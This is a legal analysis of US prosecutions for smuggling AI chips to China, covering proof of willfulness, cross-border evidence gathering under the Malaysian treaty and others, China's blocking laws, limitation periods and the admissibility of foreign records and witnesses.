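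### Messages in the Georgia case

A $170 million order for 750 servers, placed using allegedly false certificates, led to criminal complaints in Georgia against Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York state and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, they tried to buy servers from a California hardware company in the names of Thai companies and planned to send them to China. That order and a later one for 500 servers fell through, so prosecutors charged conspiracy. The case depends almost entirely on what the three knew and intended.

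The earliest messages are not especially strong evidence. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Kelly created a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership". In June 2023, Kelly wrote that someone needed more details about English's company, and English replied, "I fake these weeks ago." In July, Zheng posted about the chips' market value in China, which prosecutors say shows that all three knew the chips would end up there.

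A defense lawyer could offer other explanations. Faking a company's credentials is dishonest, but it does not show where the goods are going. Traders also follow prices in countries where they don't sell. Gerut reports that the group wanted A800s as well as A100s and H100s. Nvidia had designed the A800 for the Chinese market and could sell it there without a license until the autumn of 2023, so a conversation in July about selling A800s in China could have been about a legal trade.

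The evidence from 2024 is much stronger. In January, English asked the supplier to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread about a compliance review. The supplier replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai customer copied in. It added that US companies could not freely sell to businesses or end users headquartered in China. The next month, Nvidia tried and failed to verify the Thai end user. In April, English allegedly tried to order the 500 servers for a second Thai company and signed a certificate naming that company as the end user.

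In its email, the supplier called China an "embargoed country", which was imprecise, because China is under a US arms embargo but not a general trade embargo. Under *Bryan*, the imprecision hardly matters, because anyone who read the email and carried on had been warned that selling to China was restricted, just as the university had warned Roth.

The best-known exchange, which prosecutors included in a sworn complaint, took place in March 2024. Kelly allegedly sent Zheng a draft message to potential partners that described China as "a banned country for distribution" and invited them to act as a "pass through partner" for customers there. Zheng replied 28 minutes later, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA," and explained that those lines would draw the US government's attention to an embargo violation. When Kelly answered that others had already received similar information, Zheng wrote,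 "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence" against them.

If the messages are genuine, they are about the best evidence of willfulness a prosecutor could have, because "banned" and "embargo violation" are strong evidence that both Kelly and Zheng thought the sales were illegal. Neither mentions a license, so a court that required knowledge of the license rule might want more. Unlike Pulungan, though, they were worried about a restriction that existed, even if they used the wrong name for it. Their lawyers could argue that the draft was a boast and that there were no Chinese customers, but that would challenge the existence of a plan more than the evidence that Kelly and Zheng knew the law.

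English does not appear in that exchange. The rules of evidence let prosecutors use one conspirator's statements against another if the speaker made them during the conspiracy and to further it. But a message that English never saw cannot show what English knew, so jurors would have to rely on the group chat, the supplier's warning and the certificates. The October 2023 certificate is especially useful because it stated that the servers were not destined for China. English could still claim to have believed that the customers were in Thailand, but could hardly deny knowing that sending the servers to China was a problem.

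The case also shows how a supplier's compliance checks can produce evidence of intent. The complaint credits Nvidia and Super Micro with alerting law enforcement, according to The Daily Signal. Prosecutors can also use any alleged lies to compliance officers as evidence that the defendants knew the export was illegal, and would have less such evidence against a buyer who was never questioned.

Zheng was in custody without bail in May 2026, and prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges, according to Gerut. Federal law normally gives them 30 days from an arrest to obtain an indictment, so the deadline had probably already been extended. The outcome in June went largely unreported, and it is unclear whether a grand jury indicted the three, the deadline was extended again or the case ended another way. All three are presumed innocent.

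### Knowledge along the chain in the Florida case

The Georgia defendants allegedly planned the purchases in one group chat. The four people charged in Florida had more varied jobs, so proof that one of them knew the chips were going to China may not do much to show that another knew.

Tom's Hardware reports that Brian Raymond's Alabama company, Bitworks, acquired the hardware legally and sold it to Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never handled any real estate. According to the Department of Justice, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned and controlled Janford. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* describes Ho and Jing Chen as acquiring the equipment and sending it to front groups in Malaysia and Thailand. All four are charged with conspiring to violate ECRA and to launder money, but their other counts differ.

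| Defendant | Alleged role | ECRA counts | Smuggling counts | Money laundering counts | What prosecutors would need to show about knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho | Ran Janford with Li, bought GPUs and handled export paperwork | 4 | 3 | 9 | That Ho knew the declared destinations were false and the real ones illegal |
| Raymond | Supplied GPUs from Alabama | 2 | 1 | 7 | That Raymond knew Janford would export them illegally |
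| Li | Ran Janford with Ho and helped with routing | 1 | 1 | 0 | That Li knew the route continued to China and was illegal |
| Chen | Worked with Ho on acquiring and sending the equipment | 1 | 1 | 0 | That Chen knew where the equipment was going and that sending it there was illegal |

Tom's Hardware describes Raymond as the leader of the operation, but Ho faces the most counts. Prosecutors therefore seem to connect Ho with all four alleged exports and the others with fewer, though the number of counts does not measure how strong the evidence is.

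Prosecutors allege that the defendants knew they needed licenses and lied about the destinations. US Attorney Gregory Kehoe publicly asked why a Tampa realty company, Janford, was sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand. The people who ran Janford would know that it sold no houses, and anyone who prepared its export papers would know what those papers claimed. Jurors could infer from the false front that the organizers were hiding something, but prosecutors would still need evidence that they were hiding an illegal export to China.

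A supplier, by contrast, can say that it sold ordinary goods to a domestic customer and knew nothing of any export. Selling GPUs to another US company is legal, and the seller may never see an air waybill. Raymond, or any other dealer in a similar chain, could use this defense. To overcome it, prosecutors would have to prove the supplier knew that the customer would export the GPUs, that they were going to China, and that this was unlawful.

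Two Supreme Court cases address when a supplier becomes part of a buyer's criminal conspiracy. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Court held that people who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers had not joined the distillers' conspiracy merely by knowing how the buyers would use the goods. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than he could have used legitimately. Morphine was a restricted drug, and the company had encouraged large orders by offering discounts, so the Court thought jurors could infer that the company intended to help the doctor.

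GPUs fall somewhere between the sugar in *Falcone* and the morphine in *Direct Sales*. Anyone in the United States may buy them, and a small company might want some to rent out or resell. But a realtor has little reason to buy ten supercomputers, and most people in the business know about the restrictions on China. The more a dealer sells to an unlikely customer, and the more it changes its normal practice to do so, the more the case resembles *Direct Sales*. A single sale at the normal price is much more like *Falcone*.

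ECRA also forbids selling goods while knowing that a violation is about to occur. This charge fits a domestic seller better than a charge of exporting, because prosecutors would not have to prove that the seller shipped anything. They would still have to prove that the seller knew about the planned violation.

Some of the public evidence could support either side. Tom's Hardware describes Bitworks as a distributor of AI hardware from Nvidia, AMD and other makers. That fits an ordinary domestic sale, but jurors might also expect such a distributor to know the export rules. The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. If Janford received the transfers and paid its supplier from a Florida bank account, the supplier might never have learned that the money came from China. Prosecutors would need to show who saw the transfers, or find messages in which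 the supplier discussed the final customer.

Axelbank (2026) reports in *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* that a Tampa man who used the fake real estate office pleaded guilty to federal export violations. Ho and Chen both lived in Tampa, so that description alone does not identify which of them pleaded guilty. No outcome for Raymond or Li appears to have been public by early December 2026. A guilty plea does not prove what anyone else knew, but a defendant who pleads guilty may testify about conversations that left no written record. Such testimony would matter most against a supplier, because the shipping papers do not show what the supplier knew.

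### Whether the standard is nearly impossible to meet

In January 2024, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee issued a report claiming that the willfulness standard is nearly impossible to meet and that cases therefore often end in administrative penalties. Carlson and Huneke (2024) reply in *A Fresh Look at the "Willful" Intent Standard for Criminal Liability* that this is a myth. They also advise companies on compliance, so they are warning readers not to rely on the standard for protection.

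The chip cases since then show that "nearly impossible" is too strong. In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and the company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. AsiaOne reported in October 2026 that Ting-Wei Sun's plea in the Super Micro case included conspiracy to violate export controls. A federal court in California sentenced another defendant to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips unlawfully (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The Tampa plea followed in December.

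These cases count against the committee's claim more than they show that willfulness is easy to prove. None of the pleas required a jury to decide what the defendant knew, and a defendant who pleads guilty to smuggling need not admit an ECRA violation. People with incriminating messages on their phones are also more likely to plead guilty. If prosecutors drop investigations in which they cannot prove intent, those cases will not appear among the convictions.

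Both sides can find support in two corporate cases that Gerut describes. Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, agreed in 2025 to plead guilty and admitted that employees had transferred technology to a Chinese university. In 2026, BIS announced a $252 million civil penalty against Applied Materials, twice the value of the chipmaking equipment that went to China through a Korean subsidiary. BIS did not have to prove willfulness to impose the penalty. The committee could cite the Applied Materials case to support its complaint, but a civil penalty alone does not show whether prosecutors lacked evidence of intent or had another reason not to charge anyone.

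Congress could weaken the requirement by replacing "willfully" with "knowingly". Prosecutors would then have to prove that the defendant knew the facts of the shipment, but not that the defendant knew it was illegal. This would help convict an exporter who knew the chips were going to China but claimed not to know of any restriction, although that claim is already hard to believe from someone who made up a customer. The change would do little to help convict a domestic supplier, who can deny knowing that the chips would be exported.

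Prosecutors could convict careless suppliers only if Congress made reckless or negligent violations a crime. Supporters could argue that dealers would then investigate suspicious customers instead of avoiding questions. But the change would expose a dealer who missed a warning sign to a long prison sentence, under rules that BIS has changed repeatedly since 2022. Civil penalties already cover some of this conduct, so the case for criminal liability depends on whether large fines deter dealers. A small front company may close before BIS can collect a fine.

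A more modest remedy is to make sure buyers know the rule. Suppliers could require each buyer, including domestic ones, to sign a plain statement that sending the chips to China without a license is a crime. The certificate in the Georgia case shows how useful such a document could be in court. It would make ignorance of the law much harder to claim, although it would not prove that the buyer intended to send anything to China, and smugglers could have an unwitting employee sign it.

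For shipments covered by the November 2026 license requirement for Malaysia and other countries, prosecutors must prove that the exporter knew the shipment was unlawful, but not that the exporter knew the chips would continue to China. Someone who had shipped to Malaysia legally for years could plausibly have missed the change, at least in the first months. Defendants may also argue that looser policy toward China affected what they thought was legal. A judge in Houston ordered prosecutors to give the defense White House materials on that policy, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026).

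### One shipment and three defendants

Suppose in June 2024 a dealer in Ohio sells eight servers, containing 64 H100s, to a trading company in New Jersey. The trading company's owner declares them as ordinary computer parts for a customer in Malaysia. A warehouse worker covers the Nvidia labels before a freight forwarder collects the crates, and the servers end up in Shenzhen. Prosecutors charge the dealer, the owner and the worker with ECRA violations. They can prove the route the servers took and that no one had a license to export them, so the jury only has to decide whether each defendant acted willfully.

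The owner is the exporter and would be the easiest to convict. The false description would help prove the owner's knowledge, but the owner could say that it was meant to reduce Malaysian import tax. If prosecutors also had a message from the owner telling the buyer, "Put Malaysia on everything. They won't let us sell to China," jurors could conclude that the owner knew the real destination and that the sale was unlawful. Under *Bryan*, prosecutors would not need to show that the owner had heard of BIS or knew how to apply for a license. If the owner had instead shown the whole deal to a lawyer who mistakenly approved it, an honest belief in that advice would be a defense.

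Prosecutors would have to prove that the dealer knew about the planned export, its destination and its illegality. To convict the dealer of aiding the owner, jurors would also have to find that the dealer intended to help. If the trading company was new, paid in advance and declined technical support, a careful dealer might be suspicious. But those facts are consistent with a domestic resale, and a jury should acquit if there is no other evidence. If the buyer had also asked for Chinese power cables and the dealer had replied, "Call me about that, and don't put the destination in writing," jurors could find that the dealer thought China was very likely the destination and deliberately avoided confirming it. They would still need evidence that the dealer knew the export was illegal, such as a distributor agreement that explained the rule.

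The warehouse worker who covered the labels may have known the least, even though that act looks the most like smuggling. Many people would suspect a crime if told to cover labels, but the worker might have thought the servers were stolen or that the owner was cheating on taxes. Jurors would need evidence that the worker believed the servers were very likely going to China, such as a supervisor's instruction to hide the brand because "customs can't know these are for China", followed by the worker's decision to carry on. Without such evidence, the worker would probably be more useful as a witness, who could tell the jury which defendant ordered the relabeling and what reason that person gave.

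## Getting evidence from transit countries into a US courtroom

The dealer, the owner and the warehouse worker in that example were all in the United States, where a grand jury can subpoena records and a judge can order people to testify. A US court can also subpoena an American citizen or resident who is abroad. But it generally cannot subpoena a Malaysian freight forwarder that sent the servers on to Shenzhen if the company has no US presence, and US agents cannot search its warehouse. If the forwarder refuses to hand over its files, prosecutors need the Malaysian government to get them.

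### A request to Malaysia

Prosecutors might want a freight forwarder's file on a 2024 shipment, including the booking emails, the waybill for the onward flight and the invoice showing who paid.

Prosecutors would usually begin informally. The FBI has agents at many US embassies who can ask the Malaysian police whether the forwarder is a real company, who runs it and where it keeps its records. The forwarder might even volunteer a copy of the file. This can take as little as a few days, but the police generally cannot force a company to produce documents for a foreign case in response to an informal request, and an uncertified copy may be useless at trial. Informal contact mainly helps prosecutors write a precise formal request.

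They would make that request under the US-Malaysia mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT), which took effect on January 21, 2009, according to the United Nations' *Original treaties and international agreements registered during the month of April 2016*. The Justice Department's Office of International Affairs sends all such requests on behalf of US prosecutors. Requests to Malaysia must go through its foreign ministry because Malaysian law requires the diplomatic channel, according to the State Department's analysis of the treaty, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Malaysia on Mutual Legal Assistance* (2006). The two countries' justice authorities can then exchange evidence and follow-up questions directly.

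Malaysia's foreign ministry forwards the request to the Attorney General's Chambers. According to *Effective International Cooperation for Combating Corruption*, by the Malaysian prosecutor Chin How Law, a Transnational Crime Unit there checks that the request summarizes the facts and the law, states the maximum penalty and specifies the procedure the foreign prosecutors want Malaysia to follow. The unit will also review a draft before the request is formally submitted, which can save months if the draft has a defect.

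Malaysian law lists 13 grounds on which the Attorney General must refuse a request for legal assistance. Most would not arise in a chip case, but a few could. Malaysia must refuse if helping could prejudice a Malaysian criminal case, if it would affect an essential public interest, or if the US could reasonably get the evidence by other means. So before asking Malaysia for a waybill, US prosecutors should check whether an American carrier has a copy. Malaysia's treaty with the US is more flexible than the statute, because it lets Malaysia decide whether to refuse and requires it to discuss possible conditions before refusing.

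If the Attorney General approves, government lawyers apply to a Sessions Court for a production order. The judge must find reasonable grounds to suspect that a specified person committed a serious foreign offense, and to believe that the file is likely to be of substantial value to the case. The forwarder then normally has seven days to produce the file. Bank records require a separate application to the High Court.

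The last step is certification. The person responsible for the records confirms what they are, using standard forms attached to the treaty. The two governments intended records certified this way to be admissible in US courts, and a missing or incorrect form can mean another round of correspondence. Prosecutors also need Malaysia's consent to use the file in any case not named in the request, unless it has already been disclosed in a public proceeding. If they find evidence of a second smuggling ring in the forwarder's emails, they may have to request permission to use it.

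### How long requests take

The treaty requires Malaysia to act promptly but sets no deadline. The seven days for the production order are a small part of the total time, because the order comes after the request has been drafted, translated if necessary, sent through the diplomatic channel and legally reviewed.

*Oral answer by Senior Minister of State Mr Murali Pillai*, given in Singapore's parliament, reports that the country executes straightforward foreign requests for legal assistance in as little as 3 days and complex ones in about 10 weeks on average. Some take longer, often because Singapore needs more facts or the request does not meet its legal requirements. A request for the records of several shell companies could easily be one of the slower ones. The 10-week average also appears to cover only Singapore's part of the work, not the time US officials spend preparing a request.

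The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, reached a similar view. FATF's *Singapore's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* notes that some of Singapore's foreign partners reported bureaucratic delays, but it found informal cooperation generally timely. FATF's *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) rated Malaysia's international cooperation "moderate", the second lowest of four ratings. It found that mutual legal assistance remained underused in most investigations, including smuggling investigations. That criticism seems to concern Malaysia's own investigators more than its responses to other countries' requests, so it is weak evidence of how long a US prosecutor would wait.

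### Conduct that must be a crime in both countries

Many countries will help gather evidence only if the conduct would also be a crime under their own law, a requirement called dual criminality. The United States does not generally impose it on requests for evidence, but Malaysia does. This can complicate a chip case, because sending an H100 from Penang to Shenzhen breaks a US rule that Malaysia has no obligation to copy into its own law.

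Prosecutors can reduce the dual criminality problem by describing the conduct more broadly. In the 2013 Justice Department bulletin, Fayhee and colleagues advise presenting export violations as fraud, because nearly all of them involve lying about the goods, the user or the destination. Most countries punish false customs declarations and money laundering in some form. The advice concerned extradition, which has its own dual criminality test, but the same reasoning applies to requests for records. This approach works less well if the forwarder's Malaysian papers were accurate and the only lie was in the US export filing. Malaysian authorities would then have to decide whether similar lies to their own officials would have been a crime.

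Malaysia's export controls can also supply the matching offense. The Strategic Trade Act 2010 regulates military and dual-use goods, and its dual-use list is similar in structure to the US one, according to BIS's *Malaysia Export Control Information*. The treaty also lists offenses for which Malaysia has agreed not to refuse a request for lack of a matching offense. The two governments can extend that list by exchanging diplomatic notes, without amending the treaty or returning to the Senate. For chip cases, extending the list would be much quicker than negotiating a new treaty.

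### Letters rogatory

Where there is no treaty, a US court can send a letter rogatory, a written request from a court in one country to a court in another. The prosecutor persuades a US judge to sign it, the State Department sends it through an embassy, and the foreign ministry passes it to a local court, which helps as a courtesy. According to the U.S. State Department's *Preparation of Letters Rogatory*, guidance archived in 2008, the process may take a year or more. Sending a copy through a local lawyer can shorten the wait where the foreign country allows it.

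Defendants may need letters rogatory even in countries that have an MLAT. Only governments can use the Malaysian treaty, so a defendant cannot use it to get the forwarder's file and prove that the servers stayed in Malaysia. The defendant can ask the prosecution for anything it has already received, and the treaty expressly allows prosecutors to share Malaysia's evidence with the defense where the US Constitution requires disclosure. But if prosecutors never requested the helpful document, the defense has to get it on its own, and a judge may have to choose between a long delay and a trial without it.

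### Seven places compared

The table lists the formal agreements for criminal evidence. They differ more than the similar trade routes through these places would suggest.

| Place | Agreement with the US | What it covers | Main limits in local law or the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A drug agreement in force since 2001; no general MLAT | Drug trafficking and its proceeds, so not chips | Singapore's assistance law permits help without a treaty, but requires dual criminality and a court order for most compelled records |
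| Malaysia | MLAT in force since 2009 | Records, testimony, searches and asset freezes in criminal cases generally | Dual criminality, unless the offense is on the agreed list; a court order for compelled records |
| Thailand | MLAT in force since 1993 | Records, testimony and searches, even if the conduct is not a crime in Thailand | Thailand can refuse to protect its sovereignty, security or other essential interests |
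| Taiwan | Agreement in force since 2002 between the two sides' unofficial representative offices | Records, testimony and searches | Taiwan can refuse to protect security or public order, and may consider dual criminality |
| United Arab Emirates | MLAT signed in February 2022, which needed ratification before it could take effect | Criminal cases generally, once in force | Without a treaty in force, requests go through diplomatic channels under a 2006 law on judicial cooperation |
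| Hong Kong | Agreement in force from 2000; Hong Kong suspended it in August 2020 | Nothing while it is suspended | Hong Kong law requires dual criminality, and refusal if help would impair China's sovereignty or security |
| Mainland China | Agreement in force since 2001 | Records, testimony and searches, on paper | A 2018 law and the Data Security Law forbid people in China to give evidence or data to foreign authorities without approval |

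Singapore can help foreign prosecutors without a general treaty, because its own law allows this if they promise to do the same in return. The UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime also obliges members to help one another with serious crimes that cross borders and involve an organized group of at least three people. A crime is serious if its maximum sentence is four years or more, and an ECRA offense easily qualifies. The convention covers every place in the table except Taiwan. However, it would not apply to a lone exporter, and members can still insist on dual criminality.

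Evidence is harder to get from Hong Kong, which suspended its mutual legal assistance agreement with the United States in response to US measures over the national security law Beijing imposed in 2020. A prosecutor who finds that a Hong Kong company paid for the servers can still send a letter rogatory or promise reciprocity, but the agreement no longer obliges Hong Kong to respond.

### China's blocking laws

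Mainland China has a legal assistance agreement with the United States, but using it to get evidence about smuggled AI chips means asking Beijing to help enforce a policy it opposes. The agreement lets China refuse if the conduct is not a crime under Chinese law, or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. Importing an Nvidia server does not violate Chinese law merely because the exporter lacked a US license.

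Chinese law also discourages people from helping voluntarily. Article 4 of the International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law, which took effect in October 2018, bars institutions, organizations and individuals in China from giving foreign countries evidence or assistance in criminal cases without approval from the Chinese authorities. It also bars foreigners from conducting criminal proceedings there without approval, so a US prosecutor would need permission even to interview a willing warehouse manager in Shenzhen.

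Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organizations and individuals in China from providing data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval. A company that does so can be fined up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000). If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan and the company can lose its business license. The managers responsible can also be fined.

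These laws cover more than the final buyer's records. If the Malaysian forwarder is a subsidiary that keeps its booking system on a server in Guangzhou, it can tell a Malaysian judge that producing the file would break Chinese law. Article 36 would not cover a copy on a computer in Penang, so investigators have good reason to find out early where a company stores its data.

In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), a civil case about a French blocking law, the Supreme Court said that such a statute does not take away a US court's power to order a party before it to produce evidence. But the court must have jurisdiction over the company, so a Shenzhen data center with no US business can ignore the order.

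### The time limit for charges

Slow requests matter partly because a grand jury must indict within five years of the offense. This is the general federal limit, which applies because ECRA has no limitation period of its own. A criminal complaint does not normally stop that period from running. For the earliest shipments that could have violated the chip rule, in late October 2022, the period will end in October 2027.

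In April 2024, Congress doubled the statute of limitations for sanctions crimes to 10 years, but it left the limit for ECRA violations at five. Charging conspiracy to defraud the United States can give prosecutors some more time, because the five years usually run from the last act that furthered the plan. If a scheme ran from 2022 to 2025, prosecutors can still charge all of it after the deadline for its first shipment has passed.

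Under 18 U.S.C. § 3292, a judge can suspend the statute of limitations while a request for foreign evidence is pending. Prosecutors must show that they made an official request and that the evidence reasonably appears to be in the foreign country. The request can be an MLAT request, a letter rogatory, or another official request from a US law enforcement authority. The suspension runs from the date of the request until the foreign authority takes "final action", up to a total of three years for each offense. If foreign authorities take final action on all requests before the original deadline, prosecutors get at most six extra months.

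Prosecutors would normally have until January 10, 2029, to obtain an indictment for a shipment made on January 10, 2024. The results for that shipment would be as follows.

| Request made | Final answer | New deadline | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2026 | July 10, 2027 | July 10, 2029 | The answer came before the original deadline, so the six-month cap applies |
| July 10, 2028 | July 10, 2029 | January 10, 2030 | The answer came after the original deadline, so the full year counts |
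| July 10, 2028 | None | January 10, 2032 | The pause reaches the three-year maximum |

An early request therefore gains less time than a late one, although it gives prosecutors longer to use the evidence. But waiting is risky, because the Second Circuit held in *United States v. Kozeny* (2008) that prosecutors must ask the judge for the pause before the original deadline passes, even if they sent the foreign request long before that.

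Courts have been fairly generous to prosecutors about when the pause ends. In *United States v. Bischel* (1995), the Ninth Circuit held that a foreign government had not taken final action until it responded to the request for bank records and also to the request for a certificate authenticating them. Similarly, if prosecutors asked for waybills from Kuala Lumpur and a certificate, receiving the waybills alone would not necessarily restart the clock.

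Extending the ECRA limit to 10 years, as Congress did for sanctions, would help most with shipments that investigators discover late. Section 3292 does not help if nobody knew enough to request foreign evidence within five years. But a longer limit would not preserve the evidence. A freight forwarder might destroy its files after seven years, and staff who remember a particular crate may be hard to find after three.

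The Speedy Trial Act generally requires a trial to begin within 70 days of the indictment or the defendant's first appearance, whichever is later. A judge can exclude up to a year from that limit while a request for foreign evidence is pending, and more on other grounds, such as the complexity of the case.

### Foreign records at trial

A document from the forwarder's file is hearsay if prosecutors offer it to prove that what it says is true. Section 3505 of title 18 lets them use a foreign business record anyway, without bringing anyone from the company to court. The custodian, or another qualified person, must sign a certificate stating that:

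- someone with knowledge of the events made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time;
- the business kept it in the course of its regular activity;
- the business made such records as a regular practice;
- any copy is a true duplicate of the original.

The certificate must expose its signer to criminal penalties under local law if it is false. At the arraignment, or as soon afterwards as practicable, prosecutors must tell the defense that they plan to use the record. The judge can still exclude the record if its source or the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

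That last condition matters when the company that made the record is under suspicion. An inventory from a front company that allegedly invented its customers is hard to trust, unlike a waybill from an established airline. Prosecutors would probably offer the inventory as an example of a lie rather than as proof of where the servers were. They would not need the hearsay exception for that, because they would not be asking jurors to believe the document.

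The exception also covers only what the business itself recorded. If the forwarder's file contains an email in which a customer writes that the crates are going to Shenzhen, the certificate proves that the forwarder received the email, but not that the customer was telling the truth. To use the email as evidence of where the crates were going, prosecutors would need another rule, such as the one for statements by a defendant's co-conspirators.

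The Sixth Amendment also gives the accused the right to confront the witnesses against them. The Supreme Court held in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004) that this right covers "testimonial" statements, roughly those made to help prove a case. A waybill isn't testimonial, because it was written to move a crate, but a report that a Malaysian police officer writes for US prosecutors after visiting the warehouse almost certainly is, so the jury can normally hear its contents only if the officer testifies. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Court distinguished a certificate that only authenticates a copy from one created as evidence of guilt. The forwarder's custodian can therefore certify that the file is genuine, but cannot use the certificate to state that the crates went to China.

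### Witnesses who stay abroad

Someone may have to explain the file in person. If the forwarder's manager loaded the servers onto a flight to Hong Kong and remembers the defendant calling about it, the manager could be the best witness in the case. The treaty lets US prosecutors invite the manager, pay the travel costs and promise not to make an arrest over anything the manager did before the trip, but the manager can decline.

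Prosecutors can then ask to take a deposition (sworn testimony outside the trial) under Rule 15 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. The judge must find that there are exceptional circumstances and that the deposition is in the interest of justice. In Malaysia, the manager would testify before a Sessions Court judge. According to Chin How Law, a government lawyer asks the questions on behalf of the foreign state, although the defendant's lawyer may take part. The treaty requires Malaysia to let the people named in the request attend and, where Malaysian law permits, question the witness directly. A prosecutor would want to settle in advance whether the defendant's lawyer can do so, because if the lawyer could only suggest questions, the defendant would argue that there had been no real cross-examination.

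A defendant normally has a right to be present at a deposition, which is difficult when the defendant is in jail in Florida and the witness is in Kuala Lumpur. In *United States v. Trabelsi*, a terrorism case in Washington, the judge allowed a deposition in France without the defendant after an official explained that the US Marshals Service has no authority to hold a prisoner in a foreign country. Rule 15 permits a deposition abroad without the defendant only if the testimony could provide substantial proof of an important fact, the witness probably cannot be brought to the United States, and the defendant can participate meaningfully by other means, such as a video link. Even then, the judge must decide separately, under the Confrontation Clause, whether the jury may see the recording.

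Live video testimony at trial would be simpler, and the Malaysian treaty provides for it if both sides agree, but US courts are wary of it in criminal cases. In *United States v. Yates* (2006), the full Eleventh Circuit reversed convictions because two witnesses had testified by video from Australia. The court held that convenience and the importance of the evidence did not justify video testimony when prosecutors could have taken a deposition with the defendants present. The Second Circuit had allowed a seriously ill witness to testify by video in *United States v. Gigante* (1999), so whether a court will allow it depends partly on where the trial is.

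### The witness deported to Thailand

Chip prosecutors have most reason to study the D.C. Circuit's decision in *United States of America v. Pheerayuth Burden* (2019). Burden, a Thai national living in the United States, ran Wing-On, a freight-forwarding business that shipped American goods to Thailand. Prosecutors charged him and the company over five assault-rifle magazines and a grenade-launcher mount exported without a license. The charges came under the arms-export statute, but the problem with the evidence could arise just as easily with GPUs.

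The main witness was Kitibordee Yindeear-Rom, a customer in Thailand who had bought gun parts through Burden. Agents stopped him during a vacation in the United States in October 2013 and arrested him two days later. He pleaded guilty, received a three-year sentence and agreed to be deported afterwards. The trial was postponed from November 2015 to September 2016 because so many documents still needed translation. By the new date, Yindeear-Rom would be free and back in Thailand.

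Prosecutors therefore took his deposition in Washington in March and April 2016. He testified on video over four days before the trial judge, with Burden present and defense lawyers cross-examining. In return, the government asked the court to shorten his sentence, then deported him that April, about five months before the trial.

Prosecutors tried to get him back only after that. They sent a subpoena and offered to arrange a visa and pay for flights, lodging and meals. US agents in Thailand eventually reached him by phone, and he told them he did not want to come. The trial judge let jurors watch the video, and they convicted both defendants on all counts.

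The D.C. Circuit threw out the convictions. It accepted that the defense had already had a chance to cross-examine Yindeear-Rom, but under *Crawford* his earlier testimony was admissible only if he was also unavailable and prosecutors had made reasonable, good-faith efforts to bring him to the trial. If the government is about to deport a witness it knows it may need, those efforts must start before the witness leaves. Prosecutors had not served a subpoena, offered to pay for his return, asked him to promise to come or even confirmed his contact details while he was still in custody and hoping for a shorter sentence. His eagerness to go home counted against them because it made his refusal to return easy to foresee.

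The government conceded that the video was too important for the error to be harmless. There was no second verdict. In November 2021, a court approved an agreement to defer the prosecution, according to *Court Approves DPA for Pro Bono Client* (2021) by Jenner & Block, the firm that represented Burden. Prosecutors generally drop the charges if the defendant keeps to the terms of such an agreement.

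The ruling does not forbid deportation, and the court left open the possibility that a deported witness could count as unavailable. It cited cases in which the government had done enough. In one, the government gave witnesses subpoenas, instructions for reentering the country and money for travel, and obtained their promises to return. The court also suggested options short of jail, such as holding a witness's passport. These measures are cheap, but they do not guarantee that anyone will come back. They mainly help by making a judge more likely to admit the recording if the witness stays away.

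The court's advice on willfulness is also relevant to exporters who undervalue a shipment to save the buyer import tax. Burden admitted hiding gun parts and falsifying customs forms, but said he did so to avoid Thai customs and taxes. The trial judge had told jurors they could convict only if Burden knew "the conduct was unlawful," but did not specify which conduct. The D.C. Circuit thought jurors might have convicted him for knowingly breaking Thai law. It recommended a clearer instruction that the defendant must have known it was illegal to export the items without a license. Like most other appeals courts, it did not require the defendant to know the specific rule.

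### Evidence available without a foreign government

Because of these difficulties, prosecutors try to build as much of a case as they can from evidence in the United States. They did this in prosecuting Chitron, a Massachusetts company that sent military and other controlled electronics to China through Hong Kong. That prosecution led to the *Wu* appeal on classification. Investigators first noticed that the company had named freight forwarders as the final users on hundreds of export declarations. According to Fayhee and colleagues, that was enough to get search warrants, which produced more than three terabytes of data.

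Investigators in the Chitron case could not check millions of exported parts, so they used UPS shipping records to pick out parts made by defense contractors, then asked those manufacturers which ones were controlled. Invoices from US distributors showed that Chitron had received warnings about export restrictions, and its internal documents described orders for Chinese military customers. Chitron had its main office in Shenzhen, but its US branch had kept enough records to support a six-week trial and convictions, some of which the appeals court later reversed.

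Chip investigators can use the same method when a US company coordinated the shipments. It is less useful if the US seller knew only a buyer in Singapore and the rest of the planning took place in Asia.

Phones and online accounts can supply some of the evidence that is hard to get from transit countries. A judge can issue a warrant to search a phone that agents seize in the United States, and the phone may contain messages to people in several countries. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires email providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, even if it is stored abroad. A Malaysian broker's Gmail messages may therefore be easier to obtain than the paper files in the broker's office. WeChat messages are harder to get from the service because its owner, Tencent, is a Chinese company subject to laws that restrict handing data to foreign authorities, but the messages may still be on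 a defendant's phone.

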